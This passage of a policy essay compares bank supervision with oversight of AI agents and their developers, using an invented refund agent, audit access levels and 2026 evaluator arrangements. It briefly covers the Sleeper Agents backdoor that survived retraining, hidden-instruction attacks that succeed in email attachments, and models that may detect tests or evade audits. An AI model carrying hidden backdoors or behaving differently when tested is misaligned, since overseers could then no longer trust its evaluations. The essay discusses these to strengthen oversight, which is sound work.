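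The revision of CAMELS that the agencies proposed in May 2026 goes in the same direction. Examiners would no longer give the management grade special weight in the composite rating. They would generally need to find a material financial risk before grading management 3 or worse for poor risk management, though significant lawbreaking and unreliable reporting could also justify such a grade. The agencies would also stop listing a bank's responsiveness to auditors and supervisors among the factors in that grade, which is a strange change to make after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

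### The dispute over thresholds

The agencies argue that examiners and banks have spent too much time on policies and documents. The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs and thinks this will probably save its banks more than $100 million a year. The list of findings at Silicon Valley Bank gives the agencies some support, because it has 13 entries on computers and data and one on interest rates. The agencies also argue that the new standard would have let examiners act in 2022, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable.

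Critics who commented on the rule argued that weak procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble, and that an agency that waits until harm is likely may act too late. The agencies answered that these critics had not shown the link. Yet the urgent findings of May 2022 were about the board, risk management and audit, and they were among the better warnings anyone gave. A bank could now contest such findings by arguing that they concern only process. The Federal Reserve's review also found that a higher burden of proof had slowed its staff, and the new rule could have the same effect.

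Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has challenged Bowman over reports that Bowman pressured examiners, or removed some, after bank executives complained about them. Warren's objection is about supervision in general, but state attorneys general have asked Congress for stronger action on AI.

The new threshold suits agents poorly, mainly because it measures harm to the bank, while wrongful refusals mostly harm customers. The agencies are right that a missing signature on a form does not deserve the board's attention, but failing to test software that decides 20,000 customers' claims a month is more serious, even if the bank would survive all of the software's mistakes. The threshold would suit agents better if it also counted harm to customers, without requiring proof of a violation.

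### Remedies for the refund agent

In its review, the Federal Reserve suggested that supervisors could have sought "compensating controls" at Silicon Valley Bank, such as limits on risk, while the bank worked on its deeper problems. This is easier with an agent, because the bank can change the agent's permissions in minutes. The steps might be:

| Step | When it fits | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|
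| Lower the limit from $500 to $50 | The agent pays claims it should refuse | About 2,500 hours of staff time a month, if half of disputes are for more than $50 |
| Have employees approve every refusal | The agent refuses valid claims | About 1,000 hours a month, for 4,000 refusals |
| Suspend the agent | The fault affects many kinds of dispute, or outsiders can control the agent | About 5,000 hours a month |
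| Repay customers | The agent has already refused valid claims | The refunds, and the time to find the customers |
| Restore the agent in stages | The bank has proof of repair | Testing, and closer checks for some weeks |

Suspension is expensive, so a supervisor with no milder option might delay it, as supervisors delayed the memorandum at Silicon Valley Bank.

Under the 2026 rule, an examiner often could not order these steps and would have to persuade the bank to take them. This would be easier if the bank's own policy already included the steps, with a trigger for each. The examiner could then ask why the bank had not followed its policy, which is simpler to discuss than material financial risk.

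Finding the customers a bank owes can cost more than repaying them. If the agent wrongly refuses 200 claims a month for three months, at an average of $180, the bank owes 600 customers $108,000. Reviewing all 12,000 refusals to find them would take employees 3,000 hours and, at $40 an hour, cost $120,000. The bank will be tempted to wait for complaints instead, but if only a quarter of the customers complained, it would repay just $27,000. Traces can narrow the search. If the fault affects only claims about postponed events, and 1,500 of the refusals mention one, employees could review those in 375 hours. The bank should then write to the customers it finds, whether or not they complained.

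### Proof of repair

It is much harder to prove that an agent has stopped making a mistake than to prove that a bank has fixed a cash shortage. The bank can show the cash, but a fix that works for an agent in one situation may not work in others.

On the festival weekend, for example, the agent treated postponed concerts as cancelled ones. The bank adds a sentence to the agent's instructions saying that a postponed concert is not a cancelled concert. It then runs the same case 20 times, and the agent gets it right every time. By the formula behind the rule of three, 20 correct results are still consistent with an error rate of up to 14% on that case. They are even weaker evidence that the agent would correctly handle a football match moved to another city, or a three-day conference cut to two. The new sentence may also have made the agent too strict, so that it refuses claims for concerts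 that really were cancelled.

The examiner could ask for tests on ten kinds of changed event, with 30 different cases of each, and tell the bank's engineers about only five of the kinds. Suppose the repaired agent makes no mistakes in the 150 cases from the five known kinds, but 24 in the 150 from the other five. The engineers have then taught it some examples but not the rule. If they had known about all ten kinds, they might have fixed each one separately and produced a perfect score that was little evidence the agent had learned the rule. This would resemble Silicon Valley Bank's new assumptions, even if nobody meant to mislead.

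Retraining a model can also make a fault appear fixed when it isn't. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained a model to write a hostile phrase whenever a certain marker appeared in its input. They then found other inputs that triggered the phrase and trained the model to stop writing it. The model no longer wrote the phrase in response to those inputs, but it still did when the marker appeared. Ordinary faults may be easier to remove than one that researchers planted, but the experiment shows that a model can pass the tests used to repair it and still have the fault.

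The most convincing repairs are often outside the model. For example, the bank could have an ordinary program look up each event's official status and block refunds for postponed events. An examiner can read that program and test it with every status it accepts. The program could still give the wrong result if its source for the status is wrong or out of date.

A repair inside the model may also disappear when the model next changes. The OCC and the FDIC complain that examiners have kept MRAs open long after banks finished their repairs, to see whether the repairs lasted. That wait may be excessive for a bank's written policy. For the refund agent, examiners could reasonably keep the finding open through two model changes, or about three months, and close it once the bank has added the tests to those it runs on every new version.

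### Capital and insurance

Banks hold capital partly because even good supervisors miss things. An agent has no capital of its own, so the bank's capital absorbs any losses the agent causes.

Banks do hold some capital against operational risk, meaning losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. In the Basel Committee's current standard, the requirement is:

Capital = B × ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8)

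Here B depends on the bank's income, and L is 15 times its average annual operational losses over ten years. Suppose B is €270 million and the bank has lost an average of €18 million a year. L is then €270 million too, the logarithm equals 1, and the requirement is €270 million. If the bank's agent causes an extra €5 million of losses in one year, the ten-year average rises by €0.5 million and the requirement rises by about €2.2 million.

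This gives the bank a mild reason to control its agent, but only after the loss. Countries may switch the adjustment off, as the EU has, so two EU banks with equal income need the same operational-risk capital even if one has a reckless agent and the other a careful one. Supervisors can add capital requirements for individual banks, though they would need evidence about the agent to set the amount. Capital also doesn't help a customer who gave up after a wrongful refusal, because the bank never records a loss.

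Insurance could do more to prevent losses, because an insurer can inspect the agent first and charge less if the payment system enforces the agent's limits. The bank should still pay the first part of any loss itself, or it will have less reason to be careful. But many agents can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers twenty banks, each with a 10% chance a year of losing $450,000. It should expect $900,000 of claims a year. If the failures are independent, more than six banks will claim in only about one year in 400. If all twenty agents share a model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $9 million about once a decade. It would need a much larger reserve for the same premiums, and might prefer to exclude faults in shared models, which would leave the banks without cover for the failures that matter most to their supervisors.

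### Ratings without a record

Supervisors could grade agents from 1 to 5, as they grade banks under CAMELS, but nobody would know how well the grades predicted failure. CAMELS dates from 1979, so economists can compare decades of ratings with the banks that later failed. No such record exists for agents, and a grade for the refund agent's model would be obsolete in six weeks.

Grading the bank's control of its agents would make more sense, because that control changes more slowly. Supervisors could keep these grades confidential and compare them over several years with wrong decisions, repayments and incidents. They could also have two teams take turns grading the same banks, as in the arrangement that Agarwal and colleagues studied. If one team gave much better grades than the other, supervisors would learn this before they attached penalties to the grades.

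### Winding down a failed model

When a US bank fails, the FDIC takes it over and usually sells it or moves its deposits to another bank. If it can do neither, it pays insured depositors. Silicon Valley Bank closed on a Friday, and its depositors had access to their money the following Monday. Another bank bought most of the failed bank about two weeks later.

If a model's developer went bankrupt, another company might be able to buy the model and keep it running. But a sale would not fix a serious fault in the model itself, and switching the model off at once could stop hundreds of banks' agents on the same day. Bank supervisors have no power over a developer comparable to the FDIC's power to take over a bank.

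An orderly wind-down would probably keep the faulty model running for a few weeks with fewer permissions. Agents that move money would stop using it first, while those that summarise documents for employees could wait. The developer would have to keep enough computers and staff on a product it no longer wanted to sell, so someone would need to decide in advance who would pay for them. The refund agent's bank could prepare by deciding now which of its agents would stop using the model first, and by checking that the software vendor could reduce their permissions without replacing the model.

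## What evidence developers would have to provide

Bank supervisors cannot take over a failing AI developer, and they have limited power to make a healthy one explain its model. But a bank cannot answer every question about its agent from its own records. Suppose the invented refund agent refuses 20% of disputes with one version of its model and 27% with the next. The bank can see the rise within days, but only the developer knows whether it trained the new version to judge receipts more strictly, substituted a cheaper model or changed a filter. The bank needs to know which of these happened before it can choose a remedy.

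### The evidence file

An examiner would want the developer to keep a file of evidence on each model that banks use. It might have nine parts.

| Evidence | Question | Why the bank cannot answer it | How an examiner could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity and change history | Is this the model that the bank tested, and what has changed since? | The bank sees a version name but not what runs behind it | Compare the developer's release log with the bank's traces and nightly tests |
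| Intended uses and known limits | Did the developer build and test the model for work like this? | Many limits come to light in internal tests or at other customers | Compare the list customers receive with the one the developer's engineers use |
| Test results, with methods and raw cases | How often is the model wrong, and on what? | The bank sees only the results the developer chooses to report | Rerun a random sample, and ask for a count of every run |
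| Behaviour under hostile input | How often do hidden instructions work? | The bank sees attacks on itself, while the developer sees attacks on everyone | Try attacks that the developer has never seen |
| Training choices that affect conduct | What did the developer reward and penalise? | Training ended before the bank began using the model | Read the training records, question staff, and test for the conduct they suggest |
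| Safeguards | Which protections are outside the model, and who can switch them off? | The bank sees only the combined result | Run the same attacks with the safeguards on and off |
| Incidents and near misses | What has already gone wrong elsewhere? | The bank knows only its own incidents | Look for incidents that banks have reported in the developer's log |
| Internal audit findings | Do the developer's controls work in practice? | The findings go to the developer's managers and board | Follow a few findings from discovery to repair |
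| Access for examiners' own tests | Is the rest of the evidence right? | The bank's contract covers ordinary use | Confirm that the model under test is the one customers use |

The raw cases matter because an average can hide the result a particular bank needs. Suppose the developer hides instructions in 500 test documents and the model obeys ten of them, or 2%. The raw cases show that eight of the ten successful attacks were among the 40 documents that were email attachments. For an agent that reads customers' attachments, the relevant rate is 20%.

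The examiner also needs to know how the developer ran the test, including how many attempts it allowed. A fraudster who fails can try again, and if each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is 64%.

Banks are probably least likely to request evidence about the developer's training choices. Developers shape a model's conduct partly by rewarding some answers over others. If the developer rewarded answers that pleased users, the model may give way to customers who insist. An examiner who knows this can submit polite and angry versions of the same claim, instead of guessing which weakness to look for. The bank should also know whether the developer penalised anything the model wrote in its reasoning, because that could make the agent's traces less informative. The developer can disclose both facts without handing over its code or training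 data.

Rewriting the whole file every six weeks would be wasteful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends basing the frequency of each check on how fast its subject changes. It proposes monitoring a model's behaviour automatically, doing a fresh review after a release or serious incident, and reviewing a company's governance in depth once or twice a year. For the refund agent's model, the developer might supply new test results with every version but internal audit findings only once a year. The developer should label each result with the version and settings it applies to, so that nobody relies on it after either changes.

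### What developers disclose in 2026

When an AI company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, the company's tests and its safeguards. Companies also disclose information under the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53. An examiner could learn something useful from each source, but could not assemble the file from them.

| Source | What an examiner can learn | What is missing for the refund agent |
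|---|---|---|
| System cards | Test results, safeguards and often some failures the company found before release | Raw cases, many methods, and sometimes any card at all for a minor update |
| The EU code's model documentation form | Version, release date, intended uses, how to connect the model to other software, and facts about training | Error rates, incidents, and changes in behaviour since the last version |
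| Reports under SB 53 | Intended uses, restrictions, and summaries of how the company assessed catastrophic risks | Almost everything about ordinary mistakes |
| Agent vendors' own pages | What the product can do and which controls it offers | Usually, safety tests of the whole agent |

Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments of leading models as of December 2025. System cards often left out how the evaluators had worked, and some did not name the evaluators. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and few assessments covered how a company makes safety decisions.

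The EU form comes closest to a standard file. A developer that signs the code keeps the completed form up to date and gives part of it to companies that build on the model, but reserves much of the detail about training for officials. Those companies can ask for more information, and the developer should normally answer within 14 days, which is a third of the time that one version of the refund agent's model stays in use. The code also requires developers of the most powerful models to report on their safety tests to the EU's AI Office, but not to customers.

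California's law is narrower and mainly covers catastrophes. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published, but they must explain in general terms what they removed.

Vendors of finished agents disclose even less. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. This matters for the refund agent because a model that behaves well in conversation may behave differently once it can send money.

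Developers probably already have most of the missing evidence. They could hardly run a large business without recording what they changed and which faults customers reported. But they have had little reason to organise these records for a bank examiner, and most public concern has been about weapons and cyberattacks rather than problems such as refused refunds.

### What each kind of access can prove

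Black-box access lets an auditor only send a model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the system works, and white-box access adds the weights, the numerical settings that training produced. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which depend on this access and on how many records and staff the auditor can reach. Their cost estimates are very rough.

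| Access | Level, time and cost | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface, plus a few internal documents | Limited: a few weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Standard tests found no glaring fault | Faults that take skill to expose, and gaps between policy and practice |
| Internal records, interviews and a partial view of the system | Moderate: months, $1 million or more | The developer ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and deliberate fraud |
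| All models, weights and training records, with continuous monitoring | High: several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | The developer is not hiding a major training run or a serious safety gap | Very sophisticated deception |
| All of that, plus tamper-evident logs and checks of the hardware | Very high: continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | The developer is complying even if it has tried to cheat | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

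In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the two highest levels of assurance not yet feasible. They recommended limited assurance as a minimum for all frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

An auditor with an interface to the refund agent's model could measure how many forged receipts it accepts. With access to the developer's records and staff, the auditor could learn whether the developer already knew about the weakness and released the model anyway. Access to the weights might help show whether the model handles invented disputes differently because it detects a test. A bank's examiner would seldom need the highest level, which Brundage and colleagues intend for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

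Even limited assurance would be expensive to repeat for every version. Eight or nine audits a year would cost between $2.4 million and $5.4 million. No bank would pay that for an agent whose model costs $48,000 a year, but if the developer spread the cost over 10,000 business customers, each would pay between $240 and $540 a year. Speed is a harder problem, as it is for shared certification, because a three-week audit would take up half the time before the next version replaced the one being audited.

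An audit can also be right about what the auditor examined but misleading about the company. The auditor might test the developer's best-known model while the refund agent uses a cheaper one. The developer might loosen a filter the day after the audit. A model that is safe in a chat window might be unsafe once a bank connects it to a payment system. The developer might protect its public interface well but let too many employees alter the model behind it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies. For a bank, the simpler and most urgent check is whether the model in its traces is the audited one, with the same filters and settings.

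Auditors also need safety claims specific enough to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove such claims by the developer. An auditor could test the claim "This version obeys fewer than one in 1,000 instructions hidden in attachments," but "The model resists manipulation" is too vague. By the rule of three, supporting the first claim would take about 3,000 independent attacks, all unsuccessful. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' claims were often too vague to verify, so examiners may have to start by asking for more specific ones.

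### Trade secrets, attacks and customers' messages

Developers have good reasons not to publish all of this. Competitors could use the training methods, fraudsters could use a list of successful attacks, and incident records may contain other customers' messages. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the first two as reasons for letting outside evaluators see material the company will not publish.

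The developer could show different evidence to different readers. The public might get a summary, while banks might get the change history, known limits and error rates. Examiners would also see the raw cases and incidents. The weights and training records would stay at the developer's offices, where a few named people could inspect them on the developer's machines. Companies already do something similar in mergers, when a small "clean team" studies a rival's confidential figures but takes no part in commercial decisions.

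Secure enclaves may eventually reduce the need for trust. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run one party's tests on another party's model without either party seeing the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

The examiner should also keep some of its test attacks secret from the developer. If the developer sees an attack, it can train the model to resist that particular one, and the next test would then overstate how well the model resists attacks in general. The examiner should run the secret attacks on the developer's machines only if the developer cannot record them.

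To protect customers' privacy, the developer could replace names and account numbers before sharing an incident. It should then rerun the altered case to check that the fault still occurs, because the change may have removed the cause. For instance, if the refund agent wrongly refused a claim because it misread an unusual surname, a record with the surname changed to "Smith" would not reproduce the error.

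A developer might use confidentiality as an excuse to remove the most embarrassing findings. Brundage and colleagues describe a partial solution. The nonprofit evaluator METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic risk report, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. An examiner could ask every auditor whether the omissions changed the conclusion.

### Internal audit at the developer

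Bank examiners rely heavily on internal audit, and would find it easier to examine a developer that had a good audit department. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out how one might work. It would report to the board, as in a bank, and examine three things:

- the model itself, including whether tests of its dangerous abilities are valid;
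- the systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response;
- governance, including who can approve or stop a release.

Findings about the model are the most direct, but they go out of date fastest and require scarce specialists. Findings about governance are easier to produce and last much longer, but they can be badly wrong about what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented procedures for handling security problems but did not fix known weaknesses before hackers exploited them in 2017. An auditor examining the refund agent's developer should therefore read the rule for approving new versions and check whether the developer followed it for two recent ones.

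Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief auditor who brings in outside specialists when necessary. The chief auditor could keep the most sensitive material inside the company and still get help with tasks such as testing for manipulation. They point out that the British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced audit function to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024, so a young company does not need to start with a large audit department.

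The EU's code of practice already requires developers of the most powerful models to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate, but it does not say this must be an internal audit department. SR 11-7 made similar demands of banks' boards, and JPMorgan Chase still lost billions because managers ignored the right warnings. An audit department at a developer could fail in the same way if the board cared more about the next release than about its warnings.

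Another objection is that reviews take too long. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, according to Gomez and colleagues, and that is as long as the refund agent's model stays in use. Frequent reviews would also take engineers away from other safety work. The auditors would be more useful if they examined the developer's general process for approving versions and left the testing of each version to software.

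### Who could demand the file

A bank can use its contract to ask for the evidence, but it may have little bargaining power. Twenty banks each paying $48,000 a year would bring the developer $960,000, about the cost of one moderate-assurance audit. Large banks buy much more AI, and could ask for one file of evidence to cover all of it.

US bank supervisors can examine some of the services a developer performs for a bank, but probably not the training of the model. California's attorney general can penalise a large developer that does not publish what SB 53 requires, which is much less than the file would contain. The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce demands for documents and for access to a model, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But its job is to enforce the AI Act, and it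 might not think a bank's refusal rate is worth investigating.

In the United States, nobody can clearly compel a developer to provide the whole file. Supervisors can still impose consequences through the bank if it is incomplete. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. If the bank keeps the agent's refund limit at $50 until the developer answers, the developer has a commercial reason to reply, because an agent with a lower limit is less useful to the bank. This would work badly if all developers refused, or if banks cared too little about the limit to complain.

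### Supervising developers directly

The more ambitious solution is to give developers supervisors of their own. Wills argues for this in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* and expects these supervisors to do more than delay dangerous releases. They could pass one company's good safety practices on to the others, learn about new abilities before the company announced them, and treat candid companies more leniently. He adds that the goal must be important enough to justify the risks of official discretion, and that supervision must be able to achieve it.

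In dedicated continuous supervision, a more intensive version of this proposal, one team would follow one developer for years and receive information continuously instead of at annual inspections. Resident teams supervise the largest banks in a similar way. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. Officials supervising an AI developer would not need to work in its offices, except perhaps when inspecting something as sensitive as the weights.

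Supporters of continuous supervision argue that inspecting a powerful model at release would be too late, because its developer may already have used it internally for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about outside testers, and adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. Continuous supervision is expensive, but only a handful of US companies develop the most advanced models, and placing twenty officials at each of six companies would take 120 people.

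Finding 120 suitable people could be harder than paying them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI in the main specialist organisations, so the new agency would need to hire a large share of them or train its own. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, which shows that a government can recruit such people. But it has a budget of £66 million a year and mostly does research and testing.

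Regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee, is probably the strongest objection. Officials who spend years with one company may adopt its view of what is normal, and some will hope to work there. Agencies can rotate staff, make them wait before joining a company they supervised, and have one team examine the same subject at every company. But after each rotation, the new team has to learn the company again, and a long waiting period would discourage good applicants because the field has so few employers.

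Keeping supervisors' findings confidential is useful, but it also makes the supervisors hard to hold accountable. If officials let a developer release a faulty model, the public may never learn what the officials knew. The Federal Reserve published its supervisors' findings on Silicon Valley Bank, which let people debate them, but only after the bank had failed. An agency that supervised developers could publish its main decisions after a delay and let an inspector general read the rest at any time.

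Companies would also bear a burden, and officials might keep adding to it. Wills wants to prevent this by focusing narrowly on the most serious risks. Because of that focus, bank supervisors would still need a way to ask the developer how the refund agent's model treats hotel receipts, perhaps by sending a common list of questions through the new agency.

### Outside auditors and evaluators in late 2026

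The United States has so far relied on developers' promises. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

In December the companies agreed that by December 31 each would hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A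 bank examiner would give little credit for the hiring alone, and would ask what the auditor may see, who receives the findings and what happens if the findings are bad.

Some companies have begun to let evaluators in. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, so they can question staff and watch a model develop. In October, six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its results, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

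OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Companies can reinterpret a voluntary promise this way because nobody else has defined its terms.

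Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may be used to build better AI, and measures to pace overall development. The limits include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to develop the next. He also suggests that the government should be able to block training or releases. The wait alone would not slow the refund agent's six-weekly updates, because it applies to building new models, not selling them. The embedded evaluators would matter more to a bank than the wait, provided they looked at ordinary reliability as well as catastrophic risks.

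David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The worry is that a leading company will help write rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. That is a reasonable concern about any audit that costs $1 million. A law could address much of it by applying only to the most advanced developers and having someone else set the standards.

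Sacks prefers that companies take responsibility. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested that fears of harm from AI were becoming "a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he argued for disciplining AI companies through product liability instead of official approvals. Liability would give developers a reason to prevent expensive accidents, but it would do little for the hotel guest. Few people would sue over $180, and the EU's new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, cover injury, damaged property and lost data but not a purely financial loss.

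Amodei also has critics who want stronger rules. Responding to an earlier essay, Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Karpf and Sacks probably agree on little else, but both distrust a developer that designs its own oversight. Their distrust is a reason to have outsiders write the rules, but the evidence inside these companies is still just as necessary.

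### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors hired by a developer can start quickly and pay salaries that governments usually cannot. But they may hope for more work from the developer, which could give them a reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic, which is paying Accenture, acknowledges this problem and says that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI, which could give it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

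Independence rules help only partly. In other industries, an auditor's independence typically comes into question once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist firm with $5 million in annual revenue would exceed both thresholds with one $1 million audit. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few companies to audit.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their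 pollution. The economists changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. It is also easier to recheck a measurement of chimney smoke than an assessment of a model's safety.

Public examiners are usually funded by the industry too. Banks' fees, for example, pay for most of the OCC's work. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiner or hire a more lenient one, although a US bank can sometimes change supervisors by switching between a state and a national charter. Examiners can also compare companies and demand documents that a private auditor would have to request. However, public examiners take longer to hire, and the record of bank supervision shows that they may know about a problem for a year without getting anyone to fix it.

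Private specialists could run the technical tests, while a public body could choose the specialists, pay them from a levy on developers and receive their unredacted reports. The public body could also repeat a random tenth of the tests itself, much as the economists rechecked the pollution readings. Bank supervisors could add their own test cases, such as forged receipts and postponed concerts, and give each bank the results for the version its agent uses.
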